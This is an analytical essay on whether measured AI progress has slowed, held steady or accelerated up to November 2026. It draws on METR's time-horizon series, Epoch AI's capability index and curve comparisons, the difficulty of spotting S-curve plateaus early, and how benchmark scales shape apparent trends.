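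Progress can stay steady despite diminishing returns to compute, as long as compute keeps multiplying or developers keep getting more out of it. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that the power law holds for pre-training and that progress continues as long as efficiency keeps doubling.

If a method has a true ceiling, exponential spending only gets a developer there sooner. At the steepness Khatri and colleagues measured in their longest run, going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes about 13 times the compute. They also report that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. Outsiders cannot check whether the curves of leading models are about as steep as that of the 8-billion-parameter model in that run. If they are, a single generation could use up most of the gain available from one fixed recipe. Further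 gains from RL would then depend on developers raising the ceiling with larger models, longer answers, new training problems or better recipes. A plateau in one training run is good evidence that this work has become necessary, but it is little help in predicting how soon the work will succeed.

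## Has measured progress slowed, held steady or sped up?

On the two measures that track the field over several years, progress sped up in 2024 and had not slowed by November 2026. It is harder to say how much it sped up, or whether the same is true outside mathematics and programming.

### METR's series

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported a doubling time of seven months in March 2025 and added that the pace might have risen in 2024. Only six data points supported that remark, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum article on the later figures. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The long-run doubling time, 196 days, was unchanged, but it relies on old results for models from before 2023, which METR did not retest. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, compared with 165 on the older tasks. For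 models since 2024, it was 89 days, compared with 109. Doubling every 196 days means the horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year, while doubling every 89 days means it grows about 17-fold.

The difference in doubling time between the two task sets isn't evidence of a change in progress, since both sets cover mostly the same models. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. The confidence intervals for the doubling time since 2023 overlap (107 to 161 days on the new tasks, 129 to 211 on the old). Comparisons within each set are better evidence of a speed-up, and in both sets the doubling time is shorter the later the fit begins.

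| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
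| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | METR added it in May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The GPT-2 figure comes from the older tasks, and the figures for GPT-4 through Opus 4.5 are the January estimates. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements, and its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours in February to 12 hours after the correction. The table still gives a rough check on the fitted trends. The horizon doubled about every seven months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and about every four and a half months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6.

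Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour gives a forecast for February 2026 of about 3.4 hours with a 196-day doubling time, about 6 hours with 131 days and about 15 hours with 89 days. The interval for Opus 4.6 includes the 6-hour and 15-hour forecasts and excludes the 3.4-hour one. But this is only one pair of models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval reaches 1 hour 46 minutes. Starting from there, even the 196-day doubling time gives 6 hours.

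METR's estimate of the doubling time is more trustworthy than its time horizon for any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons changed much more. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

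The newest entries give little evidence of whether the pace changed again in 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the larger task set as nearly saturated, and Lee warned in April that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months could be a statistical artefact. That warning does not apply to the speed-up since 2024, which already appeared in the January figures. Newsroom America reports that METR found some capabilities still improving exponentially when it used the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November.

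METR's data contain one possible slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the fast pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once RL used a sizeable share of developers' compute. A reader commenting on the article sees this pattern already in the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. In this reader's view, the 80% horizon stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly as developers scaled up RL, and has grown at its old rate since o3, from a higher level. Opus 4.6 is far above the earlier trend in the 50% horizon, but according to another comment, its 80% horizon is roughly on the line through o3 and GPT-5.2. However, METR considers the 50% and 80% trends very similar, and the comments rely on a handful of models. If the commenters are right, RL produced a large one-off gain but no lasting increase in the rate of progress.

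### Epoch AI's contest of curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful test of the trend's shape. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, with y as the measure and t as years since the first observation.

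| Curve | Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + b·t | One constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | A jump, and a faster or slower second pace |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with one break | A change of pace in either direction |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t·(b + c·ln t), c ≥ 0 | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t², c ≥ 0 | Steady acceleration |
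| Power law | a + b·(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | Acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | a + b·exp(c·t), c > 0 | A pace that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at the finite date t₀ |

The analysis uses the logarithm of METR's measure, so for that measure a straight line means a fixed doubling time, and the curve called exponential means a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

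A curve with more adjustable parameters will usually fit past data better, so Epoch AI tested each curve on data not used to fit it. It used expanding-window cross-validation, fitting each curve to the early part of a series, starting with at least four or five data points, and predicting later results. It then added the next data point and repeated the procedure. It scored each curve by the typical size of its error over the following six months, a period it had chosen in advance.

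A series of only record-setting models has no data points during a stall, so Epoch AI also ran the comparison on daily values, where a stall appears as a flat stretch. It also dropped observations, singly or in blocks, to see whether the result changed. Its main conclusions held across the different ways of preparing the data.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The reasoning split, which gives reasoning models a one-off jump and a slope about two to three times as steep, predicted those three best overall. Several accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the comparison could not show whether progress had settled at a new constant pace or was still speeding up. On the fourth measure, the WeirdML index, the pace had not changed, and a single straight line was the best predictor.

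None of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling, and Epoch AI allowed most of them only to bend upward or stay straight. The reasoning split and the piecewise fit, however, could both have had a slower second slope. If progress had slowed substantially well before April, one of them should have shown it. A slowdown that began only a month or two before April would have left too little data to affect the six-month scores.

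The comparison of curves shows that the pace changed around the time reasoning models appeared, but it cannot show that they were responsible, despite the winning curve's name. Epoch AI points out that developers made several changes within a few months. They gave models more compute for answering, used more RL, and trained models to write out intermediate steps. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the break in the ECI to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and the break in METR's series to October 2024.

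### The index up to November 2026

Epoch AI repeated the ECI part of the analysis with data from 1 September 2026. Scores rose by 6 points a year across the ten record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by 14 points a year across the 13 record-setting reasoning models. The trend line for reasoning models started in September 2024 nearly 5 points above the line for models without reasoning, a gain that would have taken about nine months at the slower pace.

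Within the reasoning era, the pace barely changed. The record rose 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 12.5 in the next ten, to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Both stretches work out at almost 15 points a year. (Anthropic's own models may have sped up during this time: METR puts their rate since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier one, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*)

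The older slope of 6 points a year is much less secure, because it depends heavily on GPT-4. That model was an outlier when it appeared in March 2023 and led the index for about a year, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes. Claude 3 Opus then beat it by only 0.3 points. Without GPT-4 in the fit, the older slope rises to about 11 points a year, not far below the 14 for reasoning models. The jump of nearly 5 points remains. Epoch AI's April study is less exposed to this problem, since its ECI series began with GPT-3.5 in 2022. But a good part of the apparent acceleration may come from one slow year after GPT-4. That year also helps explain why METR's doubling time is 131 days when the fit starts in 2023 and only 89 when it starts in 2024.

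Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 on 9 June 2026 was still the index's record when Epoch AI took its data on 1 September, by which time the trendline had climbed to about 165. The index might have looked as if it was levelling off that summer, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then set a new record. Jaeho Lee put its score at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and by November Epoch AI's figure for it was 169.

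On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The line fitted in September gives 168.0 for that week, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1, so the new model was about five months ahead of the trend and just inside the interval. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call it "just one data point". They also report that Epoch AI had just changed how it calculates the index, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. That change could explain only a small part of the 6-point gap.

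These figures look more like a staircase whose steps overlap only modestly than like a steady line or a plateau. Extending a single line through the record-setting models up to GPT-4.5 would have predicted an ECI of about 146 for November 2026, some 28 points too low. A forecast that progress would flatten after GPT-4.5 would have been further off. In the earlier worked example, steps with w/a = 0.25 kept the pace far too even for the slope to double, but with w/a = 0.1 a slow year followed by a fast climb would not be unusual. If the staircase picture is right, the 14 points a year may describe the steep part of one large step, and the long-run average could be lower.

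Progress can look slower on individual benchmarks. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* examines four charts that Ethan Mollick, a management professor, had presented as evidence of exponential growth, and argues that the scores follow S-curves. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, scores ranged from about 12% to 94%, and the latest eight models all scored below the fitted exponential. The criticism of those fits is sound, because a percentage cannot grow exponentially for long. But scores can level off even when models keep improving at the same rate. Under the ECI's formula, a model's expected score on ARC-AGI rises by 47 percentage points as its index goes from 140 to 150, but by only 23 as it goes from 150 to 160.

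### How far the speed-up extends

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit RL because answers can be checked, and which developers have worked hard to improve. Epoch AI therefore cautions that other abilities may not have sped up in the same way. WeirdML is a partial test of this. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on. Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate, which would fit with gains specific to what developers trained for. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could easily have gone undetected.

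Progress is uneven even between programming and mathematics. In Jaeho Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below the older Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

For work that requires judgement, the evidence is more about how capable models are than how fast they are improving. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A model can be well below a professional and still be improving quickly, so these results do not contradict the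 trend, but they leave open whether it applies to such work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI's staff use its models. He finds that the length of real research tasks that the models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. The data cover only four months at one company, but they measure the kind of work that the benchmarks mostly leave out.

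## Can a levelling-off be seen before it happens?

Measured progress had not slowed by November 2026, but this is weak evidence of how close a slowdown might be. An S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential until it has nearly reached its inflection point, and measurements of AI progress are too rough to show the small difference between them before then.

### How faint the early signs are

The percentage by which a logistic curve falls short of the exponential it matches early on equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. With a doubling time of four months, close to METR's figure for models since 2023, a curve that is 10% short is only about 18 days behind the exponential, and its inflection point is still about 13 months away.

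| Share of ceiling reached, and shortfall from the exponential | Delay behind the exponential | Inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 27 months ahead |
| 10% | 18 days | 13 months ahead |
| 25% | 50 days | 6 months ahead |
| 50% | 4 months | now |
| 75% | 8 months | 6 months ago |

METR (2026) puts the historical error in its time horizons at about a factor of two in either direction, and more for recent models. At this doubling time, a factor of two equals four months of progress, so the shortfall doesn't become as large as the usual error until the inflection point. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans about 15 months of progress.

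Averaging over many models doesn't help much. If the errors were independent, even a forecaster who already knew the exact exponential would need more than 40 models at that stage to detect a 10% shortfall. METR's original series had 15 record-setting models in almost seven years. Some errors affect all models alike and cancel out in comparisons, which makes a shortfall a little easier to detect.

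METR measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If those estimates are too high or too low as a group, they could also make the trend bend near the top when the pace of progress hasn't changed. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3, equal to nearly five months of progress.

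The logistic curve is also a fairly easy case. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe S-curves in general by the equation

dy/dt = r · H(y) · y

Here r is the initial growth rate and H is a damping term, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling K. For a logistic curve, H(y) = 1 − y/K, so damping begins immediately and slightly affects the early data. But a process could equally have H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/K), in which case it would grow exponentially up to half its ceiling. K could not be estimated from that stretch, even with infinitely many perfect measurements.

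Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with two simulated epidemics, each in a population with a small group (10%) and a large one (90%). In the first epidemic, 80% of the large group is immune. In the second, nobody in the large group is immune, but infected members take ten days to become infectious instead of one. If the small group's immunity also differs suitably between the two epidemics, the case counts match for about 18 days and then diverge sharply. A similar problem could arise in AI if the tasks models have mastered so far, which mostly have checkable answers, are a poor guide to how models will do on other tasks.

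Sandberg and colleagues find that forecasters who fit an S-curve anyway usually mistakenly put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In another simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point kept moving later as the forecast date advanced, until the real one arrived. The researchers therefore suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think damping sets in early.

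More data from before the levelling-off may not solve this. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier generated points from a known S-curve, added errors and looked for the best fit as the points accumulated. With more than 40 points, well into the nearly straight middle of the curve, the fit was still wrong. It matched the true curve only once the data began to level off.

### The Wharton fit

Ge and colleagues, two of whom work at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, made the best-known attempt to find a bend in METR's data. In February 2026 they took the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted a single sigmoid:

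h(d) = γ · σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon of a model released on date d, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had reported that its own sigmoid fit put the inflection point far in the future.

Ge and colleagues had newer models to work with, but they also measured errors differently. They minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon. GPT-2's horizon was about 2 seconds, and GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks METR used at the time. A curve that is 10% too low at both points misses GPT-2 by 0.2 seconds and GPT-5 by almost 14 minutes. When these errors are squared, the GPT-5 error counts about 17 million times as much as the GPT-2 error, but on a logarithmic scale the two count equally.

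A fit to the raw values therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. From late 2024 to late 2025, their horizons rose in nearly a straight line on a linear axis. A sigmoid is straightest around its inflection point, so the best fit put that point in the middle of this period. METR gives a related reason for not using a logistic curve. When only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

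The logarithmic scale suits these data better. Minimising squared errors works best when all measurements are about equally uncertain. METR's uncertainty is roughly a constant factor, so in minutes it is much larger for long horizons than for short ones. The raw fit therefore gives the most weight to the measurements with the largest errors in minutes.

The sigmoid fitted well by the standard used to choose it, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair because METR did not choose its curve to minimise errors in minutes.

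Their second model splits the horizon into a base ability b and a reasoning ability r:

h(d) = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

The reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and b and r each follow a sigmoid. The fit puts the inflection point of base ability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. If the fit is right, growth in base ability began to slow about ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and improvements in reasoning then sustained the overall trend.

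Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had too few models to test their curves on data they had not used for fitting, and that their two-part model has more adjustable parameters than METR's line. They considered continued exponential growth plausible and wrote that the data alone could not rule out either view. They left it to people who know the field to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning was likely.

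### What happened next

The single sigmoid failed quickly. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for the leading models around June 2025 as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. The curve was then at its halfway point, so these figures imply a ceiling of between three and four hours. METR had already published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, on the same tasks, but that model was not among the 15 models. The estimate's interval, from under 2 hours to more than 20, was wide enough to be compatible with the ceiling.

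METR then estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. By then it had switched to its larger task set, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about five to six hours, which is half the estimate for Opus 4.6 and close to the low end of that estimate's interval. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, with an interval starting at 8.5 hours, clearly above the adjusted ceiling.

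In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander gives the Wharton paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". This criticism fits the paper's single sigmoid, whose inflection point was close to the present, as Sandberg and colleagues would have expected. It is less fair to the whole paper, because Ge and colleagues offered their curves as a plausible alternative and had a second model that allowed growth to continue for longer.

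That second model stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until about 3 July 2026. Both forecasts were too low by the spring, when the leading models were well above the long-run trend, so this period can't show which is better. The forecasts differ after July, but METR's Time Horizon 1.1 series can't test them because METR last added a model in May and the estimates are unreliable above 16 hours.

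Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found continued exponential improvement in some capabilities. This counts against an early plateau, though little time has passed since July.

A firmer test will be possible soon. In the model, the reasoning curve reaches its inflection point, at half its ceiling, in June 2026, when the base curve is already past half of its own. Neither curve can more than double after that, so the horizon in the model can never exceed four times its June 2026 length. If the actual horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will pass that limit in February 2027.

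Other measures show no plateau so far, though they differ on the pace of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index was ahead of its trend in November. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. These figures span the predicted bend, so they could hide a slowdown after July. Naam found that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew slowly from June to October, which would fit such a slowdown.

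METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that progress is accelerating. Its central estimate, as reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If the company's unreleased models are excluded, the data could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the earlier pace.

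Even forecasts that extended the trend could be too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, reviews a forecast she made in January, before METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace continued, and gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be above about 15 hours. By March she considered the forecast much too conservative, although she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

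### Early calls in other fields

Forecasters have repeatedly predicted too early a levelling-off in the growth of solar power. strategy+business' *Why Dont We Anticipate Hockey Sticks* describes a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra in which the International Energy Agency's forecasts fell well short of actual growth for 15 years running. Alexander adds the example of countries with falling birth rates, where the United Nations kept projecting that the decline would slow, but it continued at the same pace. He notes that South Korea's decline may have ended in 2025, while Colombia's and Chile's were continuing.

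Forecasts of peaks in oil production and epidemics have a similar record. Sandberg and colleagues collected decades of predictions that world oil production was about to peak, and production kept rising. One paper from July 2020 used a logistic model to predict that COVID-19 would peak that October and infect 14.12 million people worldwide. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, there had been at least ten times as many cases. Later waves and changes in policy partly explain the error, but nobody could have predicted them from the early curve.

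This list is weaker evidence than it may seem. Alexander picked his examples because they were wrong, and 15 annual forecasts made by one agency with similar methods are not 15 independent failures. Repeating a forecast also inflates the number of failures. If someone predicts every year that a trend will end within the year, and it ends in the fifteenth, they will have been wrong 14 times and right once. Their record shows that the trend was long and that it was a mistake to expect its end in any given year, but it doesn't show that the trend had no end.

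### Announced walls in AI

In March 2022, Gary Marcus argued in a *Nautilus* essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", that larger models might already be approaching diminishing returns and that they still faltered on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 the following March. By Lee's figures, GPT-4's time horizon was about eight times that of GPT-3.5. The essay failed as a forecast of a general slowdown. Marcus's complaint about truthfulness held up better, as later models also produced confident-sounding falsehoods.

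The most important of these debates began in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. In a talk that December, he said pre-training as people knew it would end because computing power was growing but the supply of text was not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that there was "no wall".

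Sutskever was talking about a method and Altman about the field, so both could have been right. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it is the last model to set a record in Epoch AI's list of models without reasoning. By then, RL for reasoning had taken over. OpenAI had released o1 two months before the reports, and it announced the much stronger o3 about six weeks after them. The reports described a real disappointment, but anyone who took them to mean that AI progress as a whole was ending was proved wrong almost immediately.

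GPT-5 caused a third round of doubt in August 2025. Many users had expected a larger leap, and the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* whether AI might not get much better. METR's measurements gave little support for a slowdown. The horizon had risen from 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in under four months, a doubling time of about 197 days, which is almost exactly METR's long-run figure. Six months later, Opus 4.6 had more than three times GPT-5's horizon on the newer tasks.

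### Calls that proved right

One sceptical response to GPT-5 did turn out well. *AI 2027*, a scenario published earlier in 2025, included a forecast in which doubling times keep getting shorter and the 80% horizon reaches four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes. A reader commenting on tdo's post doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon in 2025. On METR's older tasks, Opus 4.5 had roughly twice GPT-5's 50% horizon. The reader had predicted that progress would not accelerate as sharply as the scenario required, which is much safer than predicting a plateau.

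Sutskever's judgement about pre-training was also largely right. He based it on a shortage of text, which affected that particular method, rather than on a curve fitted to a chart of AI progress. Khatri and colleagues also predicted a plateau correctly, by fitting a sigmoid to the first half of their longest RL run, but by the halfway point the model had already made 93% of its possible gain.

The most famous correct forecast of a levelling-off outside AI came from M. King Hubbert, an American geologist, who predicted in 1956 that US oil production would peak around 1970, as it did. He based the ceiling on estimates of how much oil the country would ever yield, not on the production curve. A total of 150 billion barrels implied a peak in about 1965, and 200 billion a peak in about 1970. The same approach led him to expect a world peak between 1985 and 2000, which did not happen. US production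 began to climb again after companies learned to extract oil from shale, and it passed its 1970 record in 2018.

Epidemiologists can sometimes estimate a ceiling in the same way. In the simplest models, an outbreak starts to shrink once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has been infected, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R₀ is 3, that share is two thirds. But R₀, and therefore the estimate, is uncertain early in an outbreak, when a forecast would be most useful.

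Sandberg and colleagues tested how much outside knowledge of a curve's growth rate helps in estimating its ceiling. They simulated a curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling from five noisy points before the inflection. Over 500 trials, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These averages overstate how much can be learned from the five points, because the estimates started from the assumption that any ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, and the average of that range is already 1.

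Nobody has an independent estimate of AI's ceiling as good as Hubbert's for American oil. METR's measure has no obvious maximum, because a task can be arbitrarily long. Forecasters can more easily estimate how long developers can keep buying more computing power, but that is a limit on only one input and can't be used to predict how much methods will improve.

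## How much of the curve's shape comes from the yardstick?

As models improve, their scores on any test with a maximum score will follow an S-curve, whether the underlying ability is growing steadily or speeding up. The time horizon and the ECI avoid this problem, but they depend on other assumptions that can also bend a trendline.

### Why percentage scores level off

Suppose that a model answers a question correctly as soon as its ability exceeds the question's difficulty. Its score is then the share of questions that are easier than its ability. If ability grows by a constant amount v per year and equals v·t at time t, the score S rises at the speed

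dS/dt = v · f(v·t)

where f(D) is the density of questions at difficulty D. A typical test has many questions of middling difficulty and few at either extreme, so the score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Its inflection point falls wherever the test has the most questions. A test with one cluster of easy questions and another of hard ones would produce two S-curves with a plateau between them, and a forecaster could easily mistake that plateau for the limit of a training method.

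Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge from 2020, have risen from near chance to near the test's practical ceiling. By Lee's figures, GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 43.9%, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%.

GPT-4.1 scored 3.8 points higher than GPT-4, while GPT-3 scored 11.5 points higher than GPT-2. The two gains look closer in size when measured as odds of success on a scale that counts guessing as zero and 93.5% as a perfect score. Those odds rose by a factor of 3.1 from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 2.3 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. If the true maximum is 92%, the second factor becomes 3.3, slightly more than the first. Near the top of a test, an error of 1.5 points in the assumed maximum can determine whether progress seems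 to have slowed.

### Scales without a maximum

The ECI uses an item-response model, which estimates language models' ability and tests' difficulty together, so its scale has no upper limit as long as people keep writing harder tests. But its unit is arbitrary, so a ten-point gain has no meaning outside the index.

METR ties its scale to human working time instead. For each model it fits the curve

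log(p/(1 − p)) = β · (log h − log t)

where p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness. The formula assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount, whether the length goes from 1 minute to 2 or from 8 hours to 16.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available measure of AI ability is an interval scale, on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius does for temperature. Without such a scale, a higher score can show that a model is better but not how much better, so we can't conclude from scores that progress is "exponential" or "hitting the wall". This is a good reason not to treat a straight line on the ECI as steady growth in ability. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that the time horizon doubled, because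 that claim is about the length of tasks in METR's collection and doesn't require a unit of ability.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's assumption about doublings. The two Berkeley statisticians took METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and replaced the straight line with a flexible curve:

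log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · f(log t)

Here α is the model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve assembled from short pieces, and its only constraint is that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. All the AI models share the same f. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each model, but this did not improve its predictions.

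A second version also gives each task its own difficulty and allows for similarities among related tasks. It treats repeated attempts by one model at one task as correlated, because every attempt had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas independent attempts would have agreed only about 60% of the time.

To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly held back about a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Both new versions did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures, although some of the margins were uncertain.

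The fitted curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person half an hour were not much harder for the AI models than tasks that take a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore requires a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The correction matters most for GPT-4-era models, whose horizons METR put at 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same horizons.

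Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential rise. The method fits the curves without using release dates, so it cannot have created the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities (α) directly, after rescaling them to fit METR's axis, and the result was almost identical to METR's published series. The speed-up since 2024 should therefore appear in the abilities too, so the flat stretch probably doesn't explain it.

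The same problem could matter more in future. The horizon's growth rate is the growth rate of ability divided by β times the slope of f. If each doubling of task length beyond 30 hours added twice as much difficulty as doublings do at shorter lengths, the horizon's doubling time would go from four months to eight even if ability kept improving at the same rate. If f flattened, so that longer tasks were barely harder, the horizon would grow much faster. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the nearly straight relationship will hold for longer tasks.

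In some fields, how long a task takes humans is a poor guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding of a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks, and a similar result by Mertens and colleagues for a broad range of economically relevant work.

### Running out of long tasks

METR's estimates become erratic when a model masters most of the tasks, because too few failures remain to show the model's limit. None of the 228 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 14.5 hours at the time, but METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed that to 8 or 20 hours.

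In March 2026, METR published a study of how much its results depend on choices in the analysis. The result for Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to these choices because the model was closest to the end of the range.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable success curves | Up to about 35% lower |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
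| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 40% lower, at 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correction for errors in human times | 36% lower, at 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks and the correction together | 56% lower, at 5 hours 20 minutes |

METR warns that the correction for human times is very uncertain and that the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to a 60% reduction. One would expect a reduction because the longest tasks in a noisy collection are probably the ones whose lengths METR overestimated.

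In one experiment in the study, METR scored Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This improved its record but lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

All these estimates lie within METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6, but they could change the apparent pace. Lee gives GPT-5's horizon as 3 hours, so 12 hours for Opus 4.6 six months later implies a doubling time of three months. With the corrected 7 hours 38 minutes, the doubling time would be about four and a half months. The correction had little effect on models before Opus 4.5, so applying it throughout would mainly flatten the end of the curve. But METR's human times ignore failed attempts, and ErnestScribbler finds that counting them raises horizons by 28–47%.

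Marcus accepts that Claude Mythos Preview exhausted METR's tasks in May, but only at a 50% success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that they still leave plenty of room to measure an 80% or 95% horizon. He is right, but the 80% horizon also depends on the choice of curve. The gentle slope that inflates the 50% horizon lowers the 80% one, and METR found that other reasonable curves could double the 80% horizon for recent models.

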